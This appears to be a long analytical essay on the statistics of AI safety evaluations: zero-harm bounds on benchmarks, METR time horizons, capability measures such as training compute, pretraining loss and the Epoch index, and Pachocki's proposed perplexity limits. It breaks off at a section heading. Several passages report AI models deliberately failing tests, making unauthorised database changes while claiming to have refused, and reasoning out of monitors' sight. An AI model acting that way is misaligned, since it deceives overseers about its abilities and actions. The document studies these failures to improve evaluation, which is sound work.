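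Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model has an unacceptable harm rate p. Under the other, it has a lower rate rp, and she usually sets r at one half. After n trials without harm, evaluators multiply the odds that the model is the worse one by the likelihood ratio

Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model is equally likely to have an unacceptable rate of harmful responses or half that rate. If the unacceptable rate is 1 percent, a run on AdvBench with no harmful responses lowers the probability that the model has that rate from 50 percent to about 7 percent. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1 percent, the probability only falls to about 44 percent, because even a model with that rate would probably produce no harmful responses in 520 attempts.

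The table gives the number of clean trials that each conclusion requires, by Kaur's calculations.

| What the clean result achieves | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the model is the worse one | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Would occur less than 5% of the time at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divides the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
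| Divides the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on the prior odds that the model is unsafe and on how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Kaur multiplies these two numbers to get the factor by which the test must reduce the odds. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers a bad release 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, the factor is 100 and the last row applies.

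Suppose evaluators can afford at most N independent trials and want to divide the odds by a factor F. The lowest rate at which a clean result can do this is approximately

p_min ≈ ln F / [N(1 − r)]

With 100,000 trials and r at one half, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Dividing the odds by a hundred requires a rate of at least about 9 in 100,000. For harms below the boundary, Kaur recommends that evaluators rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. She does not claim that any particular weapons-related harm falls below it, because nobody has good estimates of those rates.

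The boundary depends partly on her choices. Her ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and a developer with cheap automated tests could exceed it if it could find enough independent prompts. She also compares the model with one that is half as harmful. Comparing it with one that never does the harmful thing would cut the required numbers by about half. Neither change would help much with a harm that occurs once in a hundred million uses.

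Kaur argues that people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether overcorrect. She audited eight evaluation suites of 250 to 2,100 items each. Seven have at least the 299 items needed to detect a harm rate of 1 percent, but none has the 2,995 needed to detect a rate of 0.1 percent. A model with a harm rate of 0.1 percent would produce no harmful outputs on AdvBench 59 percent of the time. Kaur recommends that developers publish the upper bound on the harm rate that their results support. For an AdvBench run with no harmful outputs, that bound would be 1 in 174.

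She also calculates that, with 520 prompts, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single harmful output if the unacceptable rate is above about 0.13 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, the worse model should produce about five harmful outputs and the better one between two and three, so even a single harmful output is evidence for the better model. When harms are rare, one harmful output nearly doubles the odds that the model is the worse one, while a clean run barely changes them.

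### Why a test must tell safe models from unsafe ones

The same formula applies to skilled attackers who adapt as they go. Kaur writes q₁ for the probability that a procedure draws out the harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ for the same probability with an acceptable model. If q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a single clean attempt divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same for a harm rate of 0.1 percent.

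If a procedure succeeds 90 percent of the time against both kinds of model, a failed attempt gives no information about which kind is being tested. If its success rates against the two kinds are q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, five failed attempts together provide less evidence than one failed attempt with the discriminating procedure. Developers often report only the attack success rate, which is not enough to distinguish these cases.

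In tests of ability, q₀ is normally close to zero, because a model that lacks an ability can succeed only through luck or a scoring error. Evaluators therefore mainly need to know q₁, the chance that a model with the ability would show it on their test. Kaur proposes measuring this on a reference model known to have the ability, such as one in which the evaluators have planted it. She finds that developers often build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. The measurement will overestimate q₁ if the reference model performs as well as it can while the model under test deliberately underperforms.

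### Estimating rarer events from fewer runs

Evaluators can sometimes get below the 3/p limit by collecting more information from each trial than success or failure at the whole task. One way is to divide a long task into milestones, start the model from a prepared state at each one, and multiply the probabilities of passing them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a published test of this kind, in which Phuong and colleagues (2024) tested whether two early Gemini models could carry out a four-step task related to AI systems spreading on their own. Each model failed all ten runs at every step.

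If all steps are equally hard, each model's forty failures imply a success rate of at most about 8.8 percent per step, at 97.5 percent confidence. Multiplying that limit over four steps gives about 6 in 100,000 for the whole task. Evaluators who ran only the whole task would have needed roughly 61,000 runs, all of them failures, to support the same figure.

How much risk remains over many attempts depends on what a failure costs the model. If B is the number of attempts, k the number of steps and p the chance of passing each step, the chance of completing the task is approximately

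- Bpᵏ, if every failure sends the model back to the beginning
- (Bp)ᵏ / k!, if the model keeps all the progress it has made

Both approximations require small probabilities. Under the assumptions of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, the forty failures imply that the chance of completion stays below 1 percent for up to 185 attempts in the first case, but only for up to 10 in the second. Given the same test results, an agent that can save its work is therefore much more dangerous than one that has to start over.

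The multiplication is valid only if passing one step does not make success on the next more likely than the test indicated. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample in which a hidden factor determines whether the model passes every step of a campaign or none. If the factor is favourable with probability r, the chance of passing two steps is r rather than r². The method also assumes that the prepared states resemble those the model would reach by itself, and that no other route leads to the goal. The first assumption is a concern because Højmark and colleagues (2024) found that milestone estimates can understate how often a model completes the whole task.

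Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a test to deployment scale. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model responds harmfully, even when that probability is tiny. They then measure how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. If the largest is one in 100 million among the first hundred queries and one in a million among the first thousand, evaluators can project the largest among a million queries. A test that records only whether harm occurred would have scored all of these queries as zero.

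The forecasts predicted the appearance of behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis at up to a thousand times the tested number of queries. This improves on counting successes because a developer can predict a failure before anybody has seen it. The forecasts depend on the trend continuing beyond the data and on future queries coming from the same distribution as the tested ones. Users who invent a new kind of attack would violate the second condition.

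### METR's time horizon as a worked case

METR's best-known measure, the 50 percent time horizon, uses a chosen distribution of tasks. A model's horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on two existing collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 new, shorter tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. They estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

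METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated as METR tests new models, explains the procedure. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR chose tasks that are self-contained, clearly specified and can be scored by a program. For most of them, it paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the task, and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. METR first tries out tools and scaffolds for a model on a small set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated to get its score.

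METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. It can be written as

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50 percent horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The number measures how difficult a task the model can do, and has nothing to do with how long the model works.

A safety claim depends on the far end of this curve, where the model almost never succeeds. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model would succeed 1 percent of the time on tasks of 99 × 12 hours, or about 30 working weeks. No evaluator has a set of tasks that long, so a claim about that end would rest on the shape of the curve and not on a sample. Even at the opposite end, METR declines to report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort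 the result.

The horizon also depends on which tasks METR puts in the suite. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

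Human time is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the models hardly increases between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on LessWrong, examined uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore better established than the individual model scores that release decisions depend on.

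### How models outran the hardest tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, evaluators need both easy tasks and tasks that are too hard for it. By early 2026 they were running out of hard ones. Cotra (2026) of METR reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. The human times for the longest tasks were also more often guessed than measured. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

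A set of tasks that the model mostly solves cannot give an upper bound, so the uncertainty is greatest at the upper end, which is the end that matters for safety. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of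 them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Progress on these tasks has nevertheless been quick. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

Longer, more open-ended tasks extend the range of the suite, but each trial costs more because a person needs weeks to do the task and an expert has to grade the result. Evaluators with a fixed budget can therefore run only a few trials, which makes their estimate of the success rate less precise. If twenty designs in a row were useless, for example, they could rule out only success rates above 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

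### When the sample does not resemble real use

The error rate applies only to the distribution from which evaluators drew the sample. If real use differs, they also need an assumption about how much. If no task comes up more than K times as often in use as in the test, the success rate in use is at most K times the rate in the test. With K at 10, the 299 clean trials that ruled out a 1 percent rate in the test rule out only a 10 percent rate in use. If some tasks occur in use but never in the test, K is infinite and the sample gives no bound.

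Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and less than 0.06 with the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, though they were not designed to. Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging them.

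METR's tasks also differ from most work. METR acknowledges that they are cleaner than real jobs and that models do worse on messier tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Since these are extrapolations from another index, they are better evidence of how people use METR's chart than of problems with METR's measurements.

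Tests can also underestimate a model, which is the more dangerous error. Cotra notes that AI agents have completed some very well-specified software projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take people weeks or months. A naive reading of the agents' time horizons would not have predicted this. An attacker with a clearly defined goal and an automatic way to check progress might also get more out of an agent than its time horizon suggests.

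A developer's training choices can also change how well a small sample represents a model's other abilities. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a critical range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, many of them cybersecurity contests. A company that trained its models on such contests could raise their time horizon without making them better at much else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero on the six tasks of two to four hours, and the post suggests this may be because most of them were cybersecurity contests and developers at the time were cautious about teaching such skills.

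### Trials that fail together

The zero-success bound depends on the number of independent trials, which evaluators can easily overcount. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Six runs on one of those tasks are hardly more informative than one. To learn about the distribution, METR needs more tasks rather than more runs of each task.

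Benchmarks often contain many variations on one prompt, which raises the same problem. Statisticians correct for it by dividing the number of trials by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If the 520 prompts of a benchmark came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, which is no longer enough to rule out a rate of 1 percent.

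Developers do not always report what they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts produced such a response. Readers can work out a rate per prompt but not per response, even though users receive individual responses. Kaur adds that if a skilled attacker makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, they also count as a single trial.

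Repetition matters more when a model's behaviour varies between runs. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave AI agents access to simulated company databases and checked whether they made unauthorised, irreversible changes. Across 2,128 runs covering nine models, no model caused damage on every run of any task. Among 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage, a single run missed it 80 percent of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs on one task, so an auditor would need about 18 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

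The worst kind of dependence between trials is a single cause behind all the results. If a model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately fails, it will fail the thousandth trial for the same reason as the first. The evaluators would calculate a very low bound, but it would be worthless. More trials cannot fix this, so the claim needs separate evidence that the model was trying.

### Events that the scoring misses

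A null result means the scorer recorded no successes. If the scorer catches only a share *s* of real successes, evaluators must divide their upper bound on the success rate by *s*. If it misses half of them, 299 trials with no recorded success rule out a rate of 2 percent or more, instead of 1 percent or more.

Khurdi found a systematic error of this sort. Models from one family made a change that required approval while stating that they had refused. Graders who read the transcript would have counted these runs as safe refusals. Khurdi caught them by comparing the database before and after each run. This method works where the harm leaves a trace in a system the evaluators control. It is much harder to apply to advice on a laboratory procedure, because someone would have to carry out the procedure to learn whether the advice was good.

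### Users who look for the worst case

Random sampling assumes that users also draw their tasks at random. This is roughly true of most users, and for accidental harms an average rate is the right measure. But a person who wants to cause harm will look for the tasks and phrasings that work, so the harmful cases may be one in a million in the test distribution but nearly all of what this person asks.

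Even an attacker who only guesses at random can elicit a success that a small test missed. The number of trials without a success that evaluators need to rule out a given success rate with 95 percent confidence is also the number of attempts that gives an attacker a 95 percent chance of success at that rate. A model that succeeds once in 3,000 attempts will probably show no successes in 299 trials, but an attacker who makes 9,000 attempts will probably get one. An attacker who learns from each failure will need fewer attempts.

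Evaluators can respond by sampling attackers instead of prompts. Each trial is then a whole campaign by a different person or team, starting from scratch with realistic time and tools. If 59 such campaigns all fail, evaluators can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of comparable attackers would succeed. This lets evaluators study deliberate misuse statistically, but each trial is expensive. The recruits, like the hospital volunteers, may also be less persistent than the most dangerous attackers.

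## Treating general ability as an upper limit

A persistent attacker can find tasks that a random sample missed, but cannot elicit an ability that a model is too weak to have. For example, nobody needs to test GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, for the skills of a cybercriminal. Its text often became incoherent within a few paragraphs, so it could hardly have run a long operation of any kind, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

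Evaluators can make this reasoning more exact with a general-capability measure, a single number for a model's overall ability. The main candidates are training compute, combined benchmark scores and pretraining loss. If low enough overall ability limits everything a model can do, evaluators need neither a list of routes to harm nor a set of tasks that resembles real use. Of the substitutes for complete enumeration, only this one could cover abilities that nobody has listed or sampled.

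### The argument and its premises

For a stated harm, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every ability that would let a model cause the harm requires general ability of at least some level, g₀.
2. A model at level g₀ would score at least m₀ on the measure.
3. This model scores below m₀, by more than the error in the measurement.
4. Nobody can raise this model to g₀ under the stated conditions of use and within the stated period.

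Therefore the model has none of the abilities that the harm requires, whether or not anybody has listed them.

The conclusion follows if all four premises hold. The claim that serious harm requires general ability is plausible because most serious harms take many different steps. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete 50 steps in a row about once in 200 attempts. At 99 percent per step, it will succeed about 60 percent of the time. Skill at one step does little for the other 49, but the ability to follow a plan, notice mistakes and recover from them helps with every step, and this is roughly what people mean by general ability.

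Training compute and pretraining loss are also harder for a model to manipulate than combined benchmark scores. A model might deliberately fail a hacking exercise, but it cannot change how many operations its developers used to train it. Pretraining loss is hard to fake because developers measure it before they train the model to act as an assistant. Barnett and Thiergart's objection to upper bounds concerned methods that judge a model by its observed behaviour, so it does not cover training compute.

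Narrow systems are an exception. A chess program can beat every human player without being able to write a sentence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, made allowance for narrow systems. It required developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The argument is therefore strongest for broadly trained models, and it weakens when a developer trains a general model heavily on one dangerous subject.

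### Training compute and the legal thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. For a standard language model with N parameters (its learned numbers) that trains on D tokens (words and fragments of words), engineers use the approximation

C ≈ 6ND

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case N counts only those.

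Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor could check that figure against the hardware. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed, would need about 104 days.

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The count includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations,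 including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 400-billion-parameter model would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one.

Both numbers are easy to apply, and a developer knows in advance roughly where a planned model will fall. But compute measures what goes into a model, and developers keep getting more ability from the same amount. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that pace, in a little over fifteen months developers could match a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations using fewer than 10²⁵, and the new model would fall below the European threshold too.

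Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, in many cases far fewer, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The models below that figure included some that advanced the frontier. If his figures count everything that California counts, most of that year's Claude models are not "frontier models" under Californian law.

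### Combined benchmark scores

A benchmark score reflects what a finished model does, so improvements in efficiency show up in it. Evaluators cannot simply average the scores, however, because different models take different benchmarks, and a model that took only easy ones would look strong. Ho and colleagues solve this with item-response theory, which educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Their model underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

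score = 1 / [1 + e^(−α(C − D))]

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α whose predicted scores come closest to all the known scores.

Suppose an easy benchmark has D = 1 and α = 1, and a hard one has D = 4 and α = 2 (invented numbers). Model A took only the easy benchmark and scored 88 percent, which gives it an ability of 3. Model B took only the hard one and scored 50 percent, so its ability is 4. B is the stronger model despite its lower score. The formula also predicts that A would score about 12 percent on the hard benchmark and B about 95 percent on the easy one. Evaluators can put the two benchmarks on one scale only if enough other models link them, for example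 by having taken both.

The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-5.2 scores 152.0, with a confidence interval from 149.0 to 157.0, and Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Both intervals extend further above the score than below it. A developer who uses the index as an upper limit should take the top of the interval, and so treat GPT-5.2 as if it scored 157.

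The formula gives each model a single ability, which implies that two models with the same index score would do equally well on every benchmark. Real models differ from one benchmark to another because their abilities are uneven. These differences matter little for a ranking as long as they roughly cancel out, but they matter a great deal for an upper limit, because a model could be well below the danger level overall and above it in the one subject that a harm requires.

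### Pretraining loss

Language models first learn by predicting text, in a stage called pretraining. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining loss measures how far these predictions fall short. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, builds it up from surprisal, which is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. The unit is the bit. A token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one eighth costs 3. The loss is the average over all T tokens of the text:

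ℓ = (1/T) Σ −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its average loss would be 2 bits. Its perplexity would be 2 raised to that power, or 4, so on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Many researchers use natural logarithms instead of base 2, but log-perplexity is another name for the loss in either case.

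Prediction and compression are equivalent. As Greene explains, anyone who has the model can store a text in almost exactly as many bits as its total surprisal and later recover it without error, so a model that predicts better also compresses better.

Evaluators have to use text that the model never saw in training, or they would be measuring memory. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes OpenAI staff who praise the company's private codebase for this purpose. The result also depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim, a writer on LessWrong, points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If the total loss on a passage is 100 bits, the loss per token is 4 bits when the passage has 25 tokens and 2.5 bits when it has 40. Dividing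 the total by the number of characters instead removes this discrepancy, provided everyone agrees to do it.

An average over all text can also obscure a large improvement on a rare topic. If one token in a million concerns dangerous virology, cutting a model's loss on those tokens from 4 bits to 1 would lower its average loss by only 0.000003 bits. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower perplexity.

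### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes loss as a common measure for the whole industry. AI development may look like a collection of techniques for particular abilities, but he argues that these mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of text. On this view, a model compresses text well by finding the regularities behind it. Being able to multiply, for example, helps it predict the digits after "417 × 23 =" in a document it has never seen. Pachocki concludes that surprising new abilities emerge mainly through better compression, and that a measure based on perplexity would remain usable however much of the research AI itself does.

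He also published OpenAI's own figures, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical (geometric mean) probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 percent.

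Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, where the same calculation gives roughly 50 percent. He does not know what they will be, and says "we may not be testing for them today". A falling loss might warn developers that new abilities are coming, but they still would not know what to prepare for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

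Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and his example of a milestone is a successor to this method. He also wants developers to agree, by the time they first use such models, on how to evaluate them, how to attack each other's safety cases and what to disclose.

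One reason to tie the limit to monitoring is that falling loss may make models more capable while weakening much of the other evidence that they are safe. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower loss can do more without writing their reasoning down, which leaves monitors less to read. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing models to degrade further, and models to recognise more often that they are in a test or in training.

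The proposal has several admitted weaknesses. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's set of unseen text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the published curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. According to overfeed.news, written reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, so the measure leaves out any gains from thinking at length. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but he considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify it.

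### Triggering tests, limiting development and claiming safety

The three measures become available at different times and leave out different things, so they suit different purposes.

| Measure | When developers know it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the plan | Better algorithms and data; tools and scaffolds |
| Pretraining loss | During and after pretraining | Later training; written reasoning; tools and scaffolds |
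| Epoch Capabilities Index | After evaluators have tested the finished model | Set-ups nobody tried; abilities that its benchmarks do not test |

The least demanding use is to decide which models need closer tests. The EU's compute threshold works this way, and so did the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which required a full new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). A measure is good enough for this if it usually ranks models in the right order. When it ranks a harmless model too high, the developer runs some unnecessary tests. Ranking a dangerous model too low is worse, because the model may then go untested. Regulators who exempt every model below a threshold are implicitly making a modest safety claim, that those models are unlikely to be worth testing.

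A limit on development requires more of a measure, because competing companies must be able to measure the same thing, and a company that stays within the limit must not be able to gain much ability in other ways. Nobody has to know exactly where danger begins, however, because the purpose is to stop at an agreed point until safety work catches up. Pachocki does not claim that every model above 0.70 is safe. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI's leaders published eight days after his proposal, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in his commentary of the same title, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

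Critics of the proposal mostly doubt that a cap on loss would limit ability. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, argues that a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about, and that a cap would not limit later training. He would rather cap compute. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that limiting pretraining alone is insufficient. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that a cap would at most halve the pace of progress if the trend in open-weight models held elsewhere. Kaplan (2026) lists three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki. By contrast, Tenobrus of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers perplexity much better than compute alone, because so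 much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

A safety claim requires all the evidence that an upper limit requires, plus evidence of the score at which models become dangerous. Suppose the hypothetical company that offers its model online argues that hacking a hospital requires an index score of at least 140, and that its own model scores 125. Observing that a model with a score of 140 can do it would show only that the threshold is 140 or lower. To show that the threshold is not 120, the company needs evidence that models scoring 120 cannot do it with any prompt, tool or scaffold that users might try. The argument therefore still depends on the kind of tests it was meant to make unnecessary, although on older models rather than the new one.

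Better set-ups make the danger level harder to find. Project Naptime's scaffold made GPT-4 Turbo far better at exploiting software flaws without changing the model's training compute or pretraining loss. A danger level inferred from the model's results without the scaffold would have been too high. The company would have to set its threshold for the best scaffold anyone could build during the period of the claim, and leave a safety margin for scaffolds it didn't think of.

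### Comparison with a model already in safe use

A developer doesn't need to locate the danger level if it can compare the new model with one that people already use. If the old model has caused no serious harm, and the new one is no stronger and will be used under the same conditions, the developer presumes that the new one is safe too. Under a version of this rule in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a developer can skip some outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. To qualify, the model must, among other things, score no higher on benchmarks and have no known differences from the reference model that could raise the risk.

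The record of a model's use after release is probably the best evidence anyone has about abilities nobody has named. A widely used model may handle a billion requests, far more than any evaluator could run. If none of them led to a catastrophe, and the requests were independent, the zero-success bound would put the rate of catastrophe below about three in a billion for that kind of use. The users would also have included real attackers with their own ideas about what to try.

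That number makes the record look like stronger evidence than it is. Users copy one another's prompts, so their requests are not independent. Some harms go unnoticed or are discovered long after the model helped with them. A year without known harm behind a company's filters shows little about what would happen if the weights became public. The old model's record also covers only the scaffolds available at the time.

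Two models can also have the same overall index score even though one is much better at biology. In that case, the safe record of the model that is weaker at biology does not show that the other is safe. Developers can reduce this problem by also comparing scores in each dangerous field, but this brings back the need to list those fields.

Small differences can also add up. If a developer treats each new model as equivalent to the last whenever it scores within 2 points on the index, ten such steps allow a rise of 20 points, which is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Keeping one fixed reference model prevents this, but the comparison stops being useful as soon as developers want to release a stronger model. A safety claim matters most for the newest frontier model, which has no equal already in use.

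## Measuring how hard evaluators searched

An attacker can use a model's ability only if they can elicit it. Someone who wants a model's help to break into a hospital has to find the right prompts, tools, scaffold and perhaps further training, and evaluators carry out the same kind of search. If skilled evaluators with more resources than the expected attacker fail, the attacker will probably fail too. Evaluators can make this argument even for a new frontier model with no comparable model already in use, because they search the model itself and don't need a record of older ones.

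Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse, where evaluators only have to search the set-ups that a given attacker could find. Apollo Research complained in 2024 that nobody could quantify search effort in a principled way. Since then, researchers have measured how success grows with effort and how often a search finds a deliberately hidden ability.

### Stating the claim with its budget

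A search budget includes attempts, tokens per attempt, hours of expert work and computing power for further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim is only about one testing configuration unless it also covers how the evaluators elicited the ability.

Suppose the company that wants to release its model online replaces its forty volunteers with professional hackers, who also fail to get the model into the replica hospital. It could state the search like this (the numbers are invented):

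| Part of the budget | Evaluators | Expected attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,000 | 200 |
| Tokens per attempt | 50 million | 10 million |
| Human work | 800 hours by professionals | 100 hours by an untrained person |
| Further training | $1 million of computing | None, because the weights stay secret |

The company can now claim that nobody with the resources in the right-hand column will get the model to break into such a hospital within six months. A critic can reply that some attackers have more resources or use them better.

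The evaluators need to match the attacker in every row. Extra expert time does not obviously make up for too few attempts, because a patient amateur may stumble on something that no expert thought of. Some rows are also cheap to match. In March 2026, UK AISI and the security firm Irregular tested models on hacking tasks with far larger budgets than usual. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, the company's 2,000 attempts would cost about $20,000, which many criminals could also afford.

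### How success grows with effort

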